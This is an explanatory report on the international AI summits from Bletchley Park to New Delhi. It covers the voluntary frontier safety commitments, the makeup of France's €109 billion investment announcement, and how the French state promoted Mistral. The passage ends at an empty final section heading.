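# National Champions and Investment Announcements at the Paris and Delhi AI Summits

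## What were the AI summits, and what did companies bring to them before Paris?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, technology companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland is preparing the next. At the British and Korean summits, the companies that build AI models mainly made promises about safety. At the Paris summit of February 2025 and the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the host governments promoted their own countries' AI companies and announced private investments, mostly in data centers, totaling €109 billion for France and $250 billion for India. Whether those deals replaced the safety promises is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how substantial the promises were.

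### The series and its changing name

The summits grew quickly. The British government capped the first at 100 people from 30 countries, while the French one drew more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 88 endorsements of the closing declaration.

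| Summit | Dates | Who endorsed the main declaration |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 nations (ministers) |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | 88 countries and international organizations |
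| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | – |

The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Swiss hosts have chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 summit in Geneva (BAKOM, 2026, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*).

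The key word in the summits' titles changed from "Safety" to "Action" and then to "Impact". CSIS interprets the first change as a shift from an exclusive focus on safety toward the adoption of AI. Some in industry welcomed this shift. In Energy Connects' *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised French President Emmanuel Macron for a summit that Lehane said changed the conversation in Europe.

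The size of the summits also mattered, because a hundred people from countries with advanced AI industries can negotiate a technical arrangement, while a crowd of a thousand suits a host who wants to attract investors. CSIS makes roughly the same point about Paris, saying that the decision to "go big" made consensus much harder but helped France draw interest and money to its AI sector. The Paris declaration was short and contained few concrete actions, but the United States and the United Kingdom still declined to sign it.

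### Testing at Bletchley Park

The first summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. On its opening day, the participating countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of such models. Companies did not sign the declaration, but on the second day they took part in a separate arrangement on testing.

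The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists the participants. The government participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its DeepMind laboratory, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral AI, a Paris start-up then less than a year old. China did not join this arrangement, according to Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*.

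The participants agreed on the need to assess the risks of new frontier models before and after release, especially capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. Developers accepted responsibility for devising and running safety tests, and governments for ensuring that outside evaluation also took place. Governments also planned to build the public expertise for this evaluation. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. The UK government (2023) described this as a move away from leaving companies as the sole judges of whether their models were safe.

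According to a written statement to the UK Parliament, companies at the summit agreed to support independent evaluation and testing of the next iteration of their models, and to work with the new institute so that it could test frontier models before release. Ministers had also pressed leading developers to publish their safety policies before the meeting, according to another statement to Parliament.

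This was a real concession, since access to an unreleased model is commercially sensitive, but the arrangement had no legal force. The chair's statement contains no deadline for handing over a model, no minimum testing period and no consequence if the results are bad. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their systems to the institute had not yet given it the promised pre-release access.

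### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul

The Seoul summit had a more specific outcome, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On its opening day, 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the companies. None were Indian, and nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

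The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, commits each company to a procedure:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model across its life cycle, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitors how close its models come to them.
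3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behavior or by protecting the model's unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
4. It sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard brings the risk down far enough, it will not develop or release the model at all.

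Suppose a company decides that practical help with making a biological weapon is intolerable. It then has to test whether its new model can give such help. If the model can, the company must find safeguards that work or hold the model back. Governments had similar risks in mind. At the same summit, ministers from 27 nations agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, and the UK government named biological and chemical weapons among those risks.

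The signers also promised to assign staff and money to these procedures, report publicly on how they carried them out, and explain what role outsiders had in checking them. The commitments came with a longer list of current good practices, including red-teaming (in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behavior out of a model), defenses against insider threats, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognize AI-generated images and sound.

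The only deadline was the summit in France, by which each company would publish a safety framework setting out its approach to severe risks. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said in the UK government release that the company looked forward to discussing its framework there alongside other companies. So in May 2024, at least one signer expected companies to report on safety at the Paris summit.

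The commitments left companies considerable discretion. Each would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". A company could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and it could change its approach later if it explained the change publicly. No one could penalize a company that did nothing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. There was some commercial promotion too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, mentioned the company's latest model, Llama 3, in a statement of support.

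Still, Seoul gives a better baseline than Bletchley because anyone can check whether each listed company published the document it had promised by the deadline. More organizations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before Paris, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Not every signer delivered. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, and Mistral was not among them.

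### The vocabulary of the investment announcements

The announcements in Paris and New Delhi concerned money, buildings and electricity, and a few terms recur in them.

A national champion is a domestic company that a government promotes as its country's contender in a strategic industry, through publicity, contracts, capital or favorable rules. Mistral is the French example. Macron has long championed it, according to *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI*, Kritik Bakis' repost of a February 2025 POLITICO Europe article. This status doesn't guarantee success. In the same article, Michael Jackson, an American technology investor in Paris, recalls two earlier European hopes that faded, the search engine Qwant and the cloud computing project Gaia-X. He argues that a business such as Mercedes or LVMH needs the best provider, whether or not it is local.

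Governments often justify national champions by appealing to sovereignty. One expert interviewed by the German broadcaster DW calls a country digitally sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can decide independently where to buy the rest. A country can meet that standard while buying a good deal from abroad. Other people use the word more strictly, and by their definitions a "sovereign" data center that runs on American chips may not count.

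A pledge is a company's public statement that it intends to invest a sum by some date, and it is usually not binding. MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, made one of the pledges that Macron presented at the Paris summit. A memorandum of understanding is a more formal, signed statement of shared intent, but it also normally creates no duty to build or pay. For example, a state government and a data center company might sign one that names a site and a sum but leaves the land, power supply and financing to later contracts.

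A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers on a very large scale and rents out the computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the main examples. Microsoft rents computing power to other businesses through its Azure service.

Companies often state a data center's size in units of power because electricity limits how many chips it can run. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, and a large nuclear reactor supplies between 1 and 1.6 GW. The United Arab Emirates offered to back a 1 GW data center campus in France, which would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours of electricity if it ran at full capacity for a year.

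The safety commitments of 2023 and 2024 were no more enforceable than most of these pledges. Both were voluntary statements, so the test of each is what companies did afterwards.

### January 2025

Three events in the weeks before the Paris summit changed its setting. The first was a change of government in Washington, where President Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and repealed his predecessor Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A short replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", followed on 23 January, as CFR's *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* explains. The new order called for a plan to maintain and strengthen American dominance in AI, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The mood in Brussels was also shifting. CSET notes that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's new technology commissioner,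 was promising to cut red tape and help European AI companies compete.

On 21 January, Trump announced the Stargate Project at the White House, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Stargate was a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) pledged $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion to be spent "immediately", but it said only that the company "intends to invest" the money, and Son called the larger figure a goal. That same day, Trump spoke of 100,000 jobs, Fortune (2025) reported, while OpenAI spoke of hundreds of thousands. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, according to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025).

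The third event was the release of R1, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, on 20 January. Ifri (2025), a French foreign policy institute, judged that R1 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek had 143 employees and belonged to a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its ties to the Chinese authorities were unclear, and Ifri suggests that its success may have surprised Beijing, which nonetheless hailed it as a national champion.

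If a small company could build a model like R1 cheaply, the huge data centers might be unnecessary. New America's *DeepSeek's Disruption*, written days before the summit, said DeepSeek's approach might open advanced AI to many more developers if others could copy it. But it noted OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models, and warned that efficient computing would not solve problems such as the quality and availability of data. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft still planned to raise their combined spending in 2025 by more than 45 percent over the previous year. Governments, partly in response to DeepSeek, publicly backed their national champions and presented homegrown AI as a hedge against dependence on other countries.

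Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, judged that competition had become the guiding aim of AI policy worldwide by the time the Paris summit opened. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) described the new American approach to regulation as comparatively "brakes-off" and asked whether Britain and the EU could lead on safety instead.

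The events of January explain only part of the change. The British press release on the Seoul commitments already used the name "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, before Trump's election and eight months before Stargate and R1. France had chosen a broader and more commercial summit by then, and those events gave it a rival to match. On 9 February, the eve of the summit, Macron announced France's investment total and argued that countries such as France and India could find a "third way" between the United States and China. MGX was also an investor in Stargate, so the money was less separate from the American effort than that phrase implied.

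## What made up France's €109 billion?

A single project, a data center campus that France and the United Arab Emirates agreed to develop, made up nearly half of France's €109 billion. Brookfield, an asset manager with Canadian roots, and Fluidstack, a British cloud computing company, together accounted for another €30 billion. Nine other companies accounted for the rest, with sums between €400 million and €6 billion. The figures add up to €109 billion only if the Emirati campus costs as much as the French presidency's highest estimate.

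### Five days in February

On 6 February 2025, Macron received Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president of the UAE, at the Élysée Palace. Two French ministers and a senior Emirati official signed a framework agreement on AI. According to Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025), the French presidency said the campus would have a capacity of up to 1 GW, "which represents investments of 30 to 50 billion euros".

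Piquard (2025), in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, an article for Le Monde, reports that the telecoms group Iliad then promised €3 billion on Friday and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, €10 billion. On Saturday evening, the newspaper La Tribune Dimanche revealed Brookfield's €20 billion plan. Macron gave the total in an interview on France 2 television on Sunday, after the press had reported its two largest parts.

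The summit opened on Monday. Brookfield confirmed its plan, and two French ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with Fluidstack. Closing the first day, Macron (2025) described the €109 billion as private investment, both foreign and French, in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*. The newsletter cafetech took a more critical view in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, describing those days as a vast operation to promote France.

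### The official list

Business France, the government agency that works to attract foreign investors, published a breakdown in the summit's press kit, *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025). The table below follows that breakdown, with Bpifrance added at the end for comparison.

| Investor | Nationality | Sum (€ billion) | Horizon | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW campus | UAE and France | up to 50 | none given | Framework agreement between governments |
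| Brookfield | Canada or US | 20 | 2030 | Pledge |
| Fluidstack | UK | 10 | 2026 (first phase) | Memorandum with the French government |
| Amazon | US | 6 | 2031 | Restated pledge |
| Digital Realty | US | up to 6 | none given | Program under way since 2020, plus a possible further 1 |
| Apollo | US | up to 5 | none given | Offer to finance energy projects |
| evroc | Sweden | up to 4 | 2025 | Pledge |
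| Prologis | US | 3.5 | 2030 | Pledge |
| Iliad | France | 3 | none given | Pledge |
| Equinix | US | 0.63 | none given | Pledge, on top of a 2022 plan |
| Sesterce | France | 0.4 | none given | Pledge for a first phase |
| Telehouse | Japan | 0.4 | 2026 | Memorandum with a French builder |
| Mistral | France | no sum | summer 2025 | Pledge |
| Eclairion | France | no sum | none given | Pledge |
| **Total** | | **108.93** | | |
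| *Not on the list:* Bpifrance | France | 10 | 2029 | Public bank's equity stakes, funds and business support |

The listed sums come to €108.93 billion, and a disagreement about Equinix, an American data center company, could explain the small gap from €109 billion. Business France mentioned €630 million of additional investment alongside a €750 million plan from 2022. Stargardter (2025), in the Reuters factbox *Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit*, treated the €630 million as part of the €750 million. Counting Equinix at €750 million instead of €630 million brings the total to €109.05 billion.

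If the Emirati campus is counted at €30 billion, the same list adds up to only €88.93 billion, so reaching €109 billion requires using the upper figure for the campus. It also requires counting all of Amazon's €6 billion plan, €1.2 billion of which the company had already announced at an investment summit in May 2024. Microsoft pledged €4 billion at the same summit, but Business France described that money as a complement to the €109 billion and left it out.

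Even with Bpifrance's €10 billion, the total would reach only about €99 billion using the lower Emirati figure. Macron had also described the €109 billion as private investment, and Bpifrance is a public bank. Bpifrance (2025) planned to buy stakes in AI companies, invest in venture capital funds and help ordinary businesses adopt the technology, although it left room for investment in infrastructure. According to École polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025), the bank formed a joint venture in May 2025 with the Emirati fund MGX, Mistral and the chip designer Nvidia to build the Emirati project's campus. Some of Bpifrance's €10 billion could go to that project, so adding it to the €50 billion could count some money twice.

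Business France also listed no sum for Mistral's planned data center, although Mistral told Le Monde that it would cost several billion euros.

### Where the money would come from

The Emirati campus made up 46 percent of the listed total and Brookfield 18 percent, so Gulf and Canadian investors together accounted for up to €70 billion, or nearly two-thirds. Investments by the five clearly American companies (Amazon, Apollo, Digital Realty, Equinix and Prologis) came to about €21 billion, or 19 percent.

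That division depends on whether Brookfield counts as Canadian or American. The press usually calls it Canadian, but the company moved its head office from Toronto to New York in 2024 to qualify for more American stock indexes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Brookfield Shifts Head Office to New York to Qualify for Indexes* (2024). Business France labeled it American. Counting it that way doubles the American share to about €41 billion, or 38 percent.

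Iliad and the cloud provider Sesterce, the only French companies with a stated sum, contributed €3.4 billion, about 3 percent of the total. Macron had stressed on television that the investors were not only foreign, naming Orange, Thales and Iliad, but neither Orange nor Thales is listed among the investments. The European Conservative's *Macron Touts Major Investments at Paris AI Summit* (2025) complained that the money was largely foreign and that the plan neglected French sovereignty. The money was largely foreign, but the effect on sovereignty is harder to judge, since foreign owners of a data center in France still need French land, permits and electricity.

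The true French share may also be larger. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *UAE* (2025) describes the investors in the campus as a consortium of French and Emirati "champions", so some of the €50 billion would presumably be French. The word "private" also needs qualifying, because the Emirati state backs MGX.

### The three largest pledges

The €30–50 billion figure for the 1 GW campus came from the French presidency, whose wording suggests it was an estimate of what a campus of that size would cost. That is consistent with *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, 2025), which puts the cost of 1 GW of data center with Nvidia's newest chips at €40–50 billion. Neither the French foreign ministry nor the Emirati president's office gave a sum. The Emirati statement, *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (mohamedbinzayed.ae,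 2025), described an agreement "targeting investment" in the campus and a shared commitment to "exploring" projects in chips, data centers and training.

The campus had no site at the time, and its backers were to announce a first phase of investment that May. Even so, the French figure for the investment became more definite within days. The presidency had given a range on 6 February, and the press kit gave the amount as "up to" €50 billion. On 14 February, Business France's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) stated that the UAE was to build a €50 billion campus.

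Brookfield was more specific about how it would spend its money. Brookfield (2025) assigned up to €15 billion to data centers through Data4, its Paris developer, and €5 billion to related infrastructure such as data transfer and power generation, all by 2030. Data4 already planned more than 500 MW in France and now aimed to triple that. This was probably the most credible of the three large pledges, since Brookfield owned an established developer with projects under way. Even so, the company included the usual legal warning against relying unduly on such forecasts. According to Euronext's *Major investment pledges Choose France summit*, Brookfield later raised the sum to €30 billion.

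Fluidstack, founded at Oxford in 2017, rents computing power to AI developers, including Mistral. Its memorandum concerned a supercomputer of up to 1 GW that would run on low-carbon electricity, mostly nuclear. Fluidstack promised €10 billion for a first phase, due to operate in 2026, and expansion beyond 1 GW by 2028. The company cited "strong interest" from its financial partners, which does not mean it had the money, but Macron called the deal a "€10 billion agreement".

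### What the sums measured

The sums on the list cover different things, so the cost per gigawatt of planned capacity varies widely. The Emirati campus would cost as much as €50 billion per gigawatt. The Swedish company evroc planned to spend up to €4 billion on a 96 MW data center near the Riviera with room for 50,000 AI chips, or about €42 billion per gigawatt. Prologis, which mainly owns warehouses, planned 400 MW for €3.5 billion, or about €9 billion per gigawatt. Digital Realty's 13 new data centers would cost about €8 billion per gigawatt.

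Chips probably explain most of the difference. A landlord such as Digital Realty supplies the building, power and cooling, and its customers install their own servers. The higher figures seem to include the chips, which are the most expensive part of an AI data center and go out of date long before the building does.

Fluidstack's figure is hard to place on this scale. The company expected the first phase to hold close to 500,000 advanced chips, and Piquard notes that these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $20,000 apiece, they would cost $10 billion, almost exactly what Fluidstack promised for the entire phase. Either customers would pay for many of the chips or the final bill would be much higher.

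The list also mixes different periods and types of finance. Digital Realty's €6 billion covers a building program that began in 2020, so the company had already spent part of it. The only new money was a further €1 billion that it was "planning to potentially invest". Apollo, an American investment firm, offered up to €5 billion of long-term capital for energy projects that might never involve a data center. Stargardter gives Apollo's sum in dollars, which would make it slightly smaller.

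Some of these inconsistencies lower the total. Business France counted the full estimated cost of the Emirati campus but only the first phase of Fluidstack's and Sesterce's projects. If it had also counted Fluidstack's one-gigawatt project at €50 billion, the total would have been about €149 billion. The €109 billion is best read as a rough indication of investors' interest in France, since it doesn't consistently measure either new money or computing capacity.

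### The comparison with Stargate

Macron told France 2 that the total was, for France, the equivalent of what the United States had announced with Stargate. The next day he said it was "exactly the same" if one compared the two countries as markets.

Per person, this is about right. Stargate's $500 billion is roughly $1,470 for each of about 340 million Americans. The French total, about $112 billion at the exchange rate of the time, is roughly $1,650 for each of France's 68 million people. If the Emirati campus costs only €30 billion, the French figure falls to about $1,350, slightly below the American one.

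France's total is even more impressive relative to the size of its economy. Doan and colleagues put French output at about a tenth of American output, so a proportionate sum would be $50 billion, and France announced more than twice that.

The comparison is less favorable to France when spending is measured per year. OpenAI and its partners planned to spend Stargate's $500 billion over four years, or about $370 per American per year. Several of the French projects ran to 2030 or 2031, and the largest had no end date. Spread over six years, the French total would be about $275 per person per year, a quarter less than Stargate.

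A bigger problem is that Stargate was one project, while the French list gathered nearly every large data center plan in the country. Doan and colleagues report that American hyperscalers spent more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024. Some of that went to sites outside the United States, but the one-year figure roughly matched France's multi-year total.

Stargate was also only a stated ambition, as its backers' wording in January had made clear. Doan and colleagues acknowledged doubts that Stargate would ever spend that much, but argued that Europe had to build anyway because the collapse of the dot-com bubble had not prevented the rise of the big cloud companies. Macron was therefore comparing two sets of intentions, and the arithmetic shows only that the two announcements were of similar proportions.

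### InvestAI

Macron also hoped the French total would prompt the rest of Europe to act, and described the summit as a wake-up call for European strategy. On 11 February, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI across the EU.

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, had pledged €150 billion of that sum, and the Commission added the other €50 billion. The initiative's backers included the American investment firms General Catalyst, KKR and Blackstone and the Swedish firm EQT, and more than 60 companies took part, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Like the French total, the European one relied on private investors, several of them American, to carry out a policy that European leaders justified partly as a way to depend less on the United States.

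Adding the French and European totals together would be a mistake, because an investor could count the same data center in France toward both.

### The argument that France needed more

Some critics thought the French sum was too small. On the day the summit opened, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris think tank, published a paper by the senior civil servant Doan, the Berkeley economist Levy and the AI researcher Storchan. They estimated that France needed €250–300 billion, more than twice what Macron had announced.

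They started from the relative size of the French and American economies. To have a tenth of America's AI computing capacity, France would need 5–6 GW by 2028, which would cost €250–300 billion at €50 billion per gigawatt. Europe as a whole then had about 0.25 GW, or 4–5 percent of the world's AI capacity. They estimated that it would need €600–850 billion, three to four times the InvestAI total.

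The estimate is sensitive to the assumed price and capacity. At €40 billion per gigawatt, the lower end of Doan and colleagues' price range, the cost to France falls to €200–240 billion. The capacity target is a tenth of American AI data center capacity, which was forecast to grow from 3.3 GW in 2023 to 56 GW in 2028. If American companies build less, the target would be smaller and cost less to meet. France also may not need a fixed share of American capacity. Doan and colleagues thought it did, because they expected computing power to become as essential to the economy as coal was in the nineteenth century.

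They also doubted that private investors could pay for everything. They proposed joint European borrowing, lighter capital rules for insurers and banks that finance AI infrastructure, and tax-favored investment funds open to ordinary savers.

Macron pitched France to investors on its electricity supply and on 35 sites that the government had identified for data centers. "Plug, baby, plug," he told them. France had exported a net 89 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and two 1 GW campuses running at full capacity would use about a fifth of that. But Piquard reported that data centers were already straining local networks around Paris and in Marseille, and that the rush for capacity was hard to reconcile with the summit's message about "frugal" AI.

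Doan and colleagues estimated that a new data center in France took five years or more to build because of permits, lawsuits and grid connections. Parliament had not yet passed a bill to speed up the process. The government and the grid operator were considering faster connections of up to 1 GW for a short list of sites, but only by 2028 or 2029. Fluidstack had promised to switch on its first phase in 2026.

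## How did France promote Mistral?

France promoted Mistral mainly through Macron, who recommended its chatbot on television, urged large French companies to work with it and often hosted its chief executive at the Élysée. The state also argued for lighter European rules, helped Mistral find electricity and bought shares in the company through Bpifrance. Mistral is now one of Europe's most valuable private technology companies, but it runs on American chips, and foreign investors have led its funding rounds.

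Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). From the start, the company has released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American models are closed, so customers use them over the internet and can lose access.

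### Help before the summit

In late 2023, France tried to weaken parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to help companies such as Mistral. The attempt failed, according to GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire*. Modern Ghana's *AI showcase pays off for France* quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at Ifri, telling the French broadcaster RFI that France had wanted to protect "this French nugget".

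The government had more success helping Mistral find electricity. Mistral had trained its models on Microsoft's and Google's clouds and now wanted its own computing cluster. In the summer of 2024, officials contacted data center companies to make sure Mistral could find the capacity in France rather than elsewhere in Europe. According to DCD's *Vive la révolution* (2025), the project went to Eclairion, a French company founded in 2021. Charles Huot, Eclairion's head of development, said no one else in France could find 40 MW in 2025. Huot had a commercial interest in saying so, but the officials' outreach may still have been the most useful thing the state did for Mistral, because it settled where the company would build.

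### Le Chat and the summit

Mistral released its chatbot, Le Chat, as a phone app the week before the summit. In a television interview, Macron told viewers to "go and download Le Chat" rather than OpenAI's ChatGPT. Kowatek's *Mistral gets down to business* described an "unprecedented support campaign" by leading French policymakers.

Le Chat passed one million downloads within two weeks and became the most popular free iPhone app in France, according to TechCentral.ie's *ChatGPT competitor Le Chat surpasses 1m downloads* (2025). Sultanli (2025), in *French AI Surpasses Its Competitors*, named Macron's appeal as a key reason. It is hard to tell how much the appeal helped, since the app was new and the summit was drawing attention to French AI anyway. Downloads are also weak evidence of regular use, and de Roucy-Rochegonde cautioned at the time that it was too early to know how widely people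 would adopt the app.

Mistral was prominent at the summit. Its Le Chat app was among the announcements, and the government's press kit listed the company's planned data center. On the second day, Macron walked through Station F, a large start-up hub in Paris, where French AI executives crowded the hall hoping to speak to him. Rose (2025) reported in *French tech seeks more investment and easier rules at Paris AI summit* that one participant told Macron he also needed to "bring the entire country on board".

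Mensch used the summit to present Mistral as a supplier to businesses. He said the company had begun by making strong models for laptops and was now building custom applications for enterprises, work for which it needed large customers more than downloads.

### Customers and public money

Energy Connects reported in June 2026 that Macron encouraged France's largest companies to partner with Mistral, but it did not name the companies. He made a similar public appeal at a Paris conference in November 2025, saying that Europeans had to "stop being naïve" and asking industry and public authorities to support European AI, according to Science|Business' *France leads push for widespread adoption of European AI*.

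In August 2026, five large organizations bought multi-year units of computing from data centers that Mistral had yet to build, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). The buyers were ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that produce advanced chips; Amadeus, a travel technology company; Capgemini, a consultancy; CMA CGM, a shipping group; and Caisse des Dépôts, a French financial institution. At least two of them had reasons to support Mistral besides wanting computing power, since ASML is a major shareholder and the French state owns Caisse des Dépôts. The others may simply have wanted the computing power. There is no direct evidence that Macron's encouragement led to any of these sales.

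The French armed forces are also a Mistral customer (Dastin, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*). The state is therefore paying for the company's product, which is firmer support than a presidential recommendation.

Bpifrance is a shareholder in Mistral, but probably a fairly small one. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists it among the existing investors that took part in the September 2025 funding round. ASML provided €1.3 billion of that round, according to Sacra's *Mistral*, leaving about €400 million for Bpifrance and at least six others. The bank is also Mistral's partner in the joint venture behind the Emirati-backed campus, now planned for Fouju, southeast of Paris.

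Mistral was due to attend the G7 summit that Macron hosted in June 2026, where France aimed to show alternatives to the American giants. But Macron's personal support will not last indefinitely, because he cannot run again in 2027, and Energy Connects noted that it was unclear who would take over his political camp.

### The cluster at Bruyères-le-Châtel

Mistral's contribution to the summit's investment list was a computing cluster at Bruyères-le-Châtel, a commune southwest of Paris. The first phase was to have 18,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 40 MW of power. Eclairion puts its equipment in large containers on steel platforms, and Mistral would fill 66 containers, each drawing 600 kW. Huot said Mistral would take all the power then available on the site but only half the space.

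Reports differ on who would supply the hardware. In March 2025, Fluidstack announced that it was building the cluster with Eclairion and called it Europe's largest AI supercomputer. DCD's feature, first published in the June 2025 issue of its magazine, named the French cloud company Scaleway as the supplier. In 2026, Fluidstack withdrew from two French projects, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. One was its own €10 billion project at Bosquel in northern France, and the other, south of Paris, involved Mistral and Eclairion.

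The second location, which The Energy Mag does not name, is almost certainly Bruyères-le-Châtel. Fluidstack's announcement describes a project with the same two partners in that commune, 40 km south of Paris. Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel* also lists Mistral's February 2025 agreement and its 2026 financing under a single Eclairion facility. Mistral may have changed suppliers well before Fluidstack's exit became public, or Fluidstack and Scaleway may both have been involved for a time.

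Either way, the project survived. On 30 March 2026, Mistral announced that it had completed a loan of $830 million, or €722 million (Laurent, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*, 2026). Seven banks lent the money to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for Bruyères-le-Châtel (La Clé Publique, *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne*, 2026). That is about $60,000 per chip, which presumably includes servers and networking.

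By June 2026, Mistral said that the first part of the cluster was operating, according to ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (2026). ChatAI reports that the site has a capacity of 44 MW and 18,000 chips, the originally planned number. The loan may have paid for only some of the chips, or ChatAI may have repeated the old number. The government's press kit had set a target of summer 2025, so the cluster was probably several months late, but it was running within a year and a half of the summit.

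Mistral signed a $1.2 billion data center deal in Sweden in February 2026, according to DCD's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). It aims to have 1 GW of computing capacity by 2030, more than 20 times the capacity of Bruyères-le-Châtel.

### Who owns Mistral?

American venture capital firms led Mistral's early funding rounds. Manufacturers have led more recent ones, as The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* reports. The table shows four of the rounds.

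| Date | Sum | Lead investors | Valuation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (US) | not given |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | not given |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung (South Korea), with PSG Equity (US) and the Scaleup Europe Fund (EU) | over €21 billion |

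None of these lead investors is French. ASML became the largest shareholder in 2025, but its €1.3 billion investment gave it about 11 percent of a company valued at €11.7 billion, far from a controlling stake. Investors in the 2026 round included the state of Luxembourg and funds managed by the American firm BlackRock, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion Series D At More Than €21 Billion Valuation* also lists French investors, including BNP Paribas and Eurazeo.

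The European Commission set up the Scaleup Europe Fund, of about €5 billion, so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. The fund took part in Mistral's 2026 funding round, so support for Mistral is now European as well as French policy.

The Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, Germany's main hope in AI models, but Mistral has stayed independent. Its high valuation makes a takeover difficult for all but the largest companies. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, said in September 2026 that listing its shares on a stock exchange remained an option but that the company was not in discussions about it.

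### Chips and cloud

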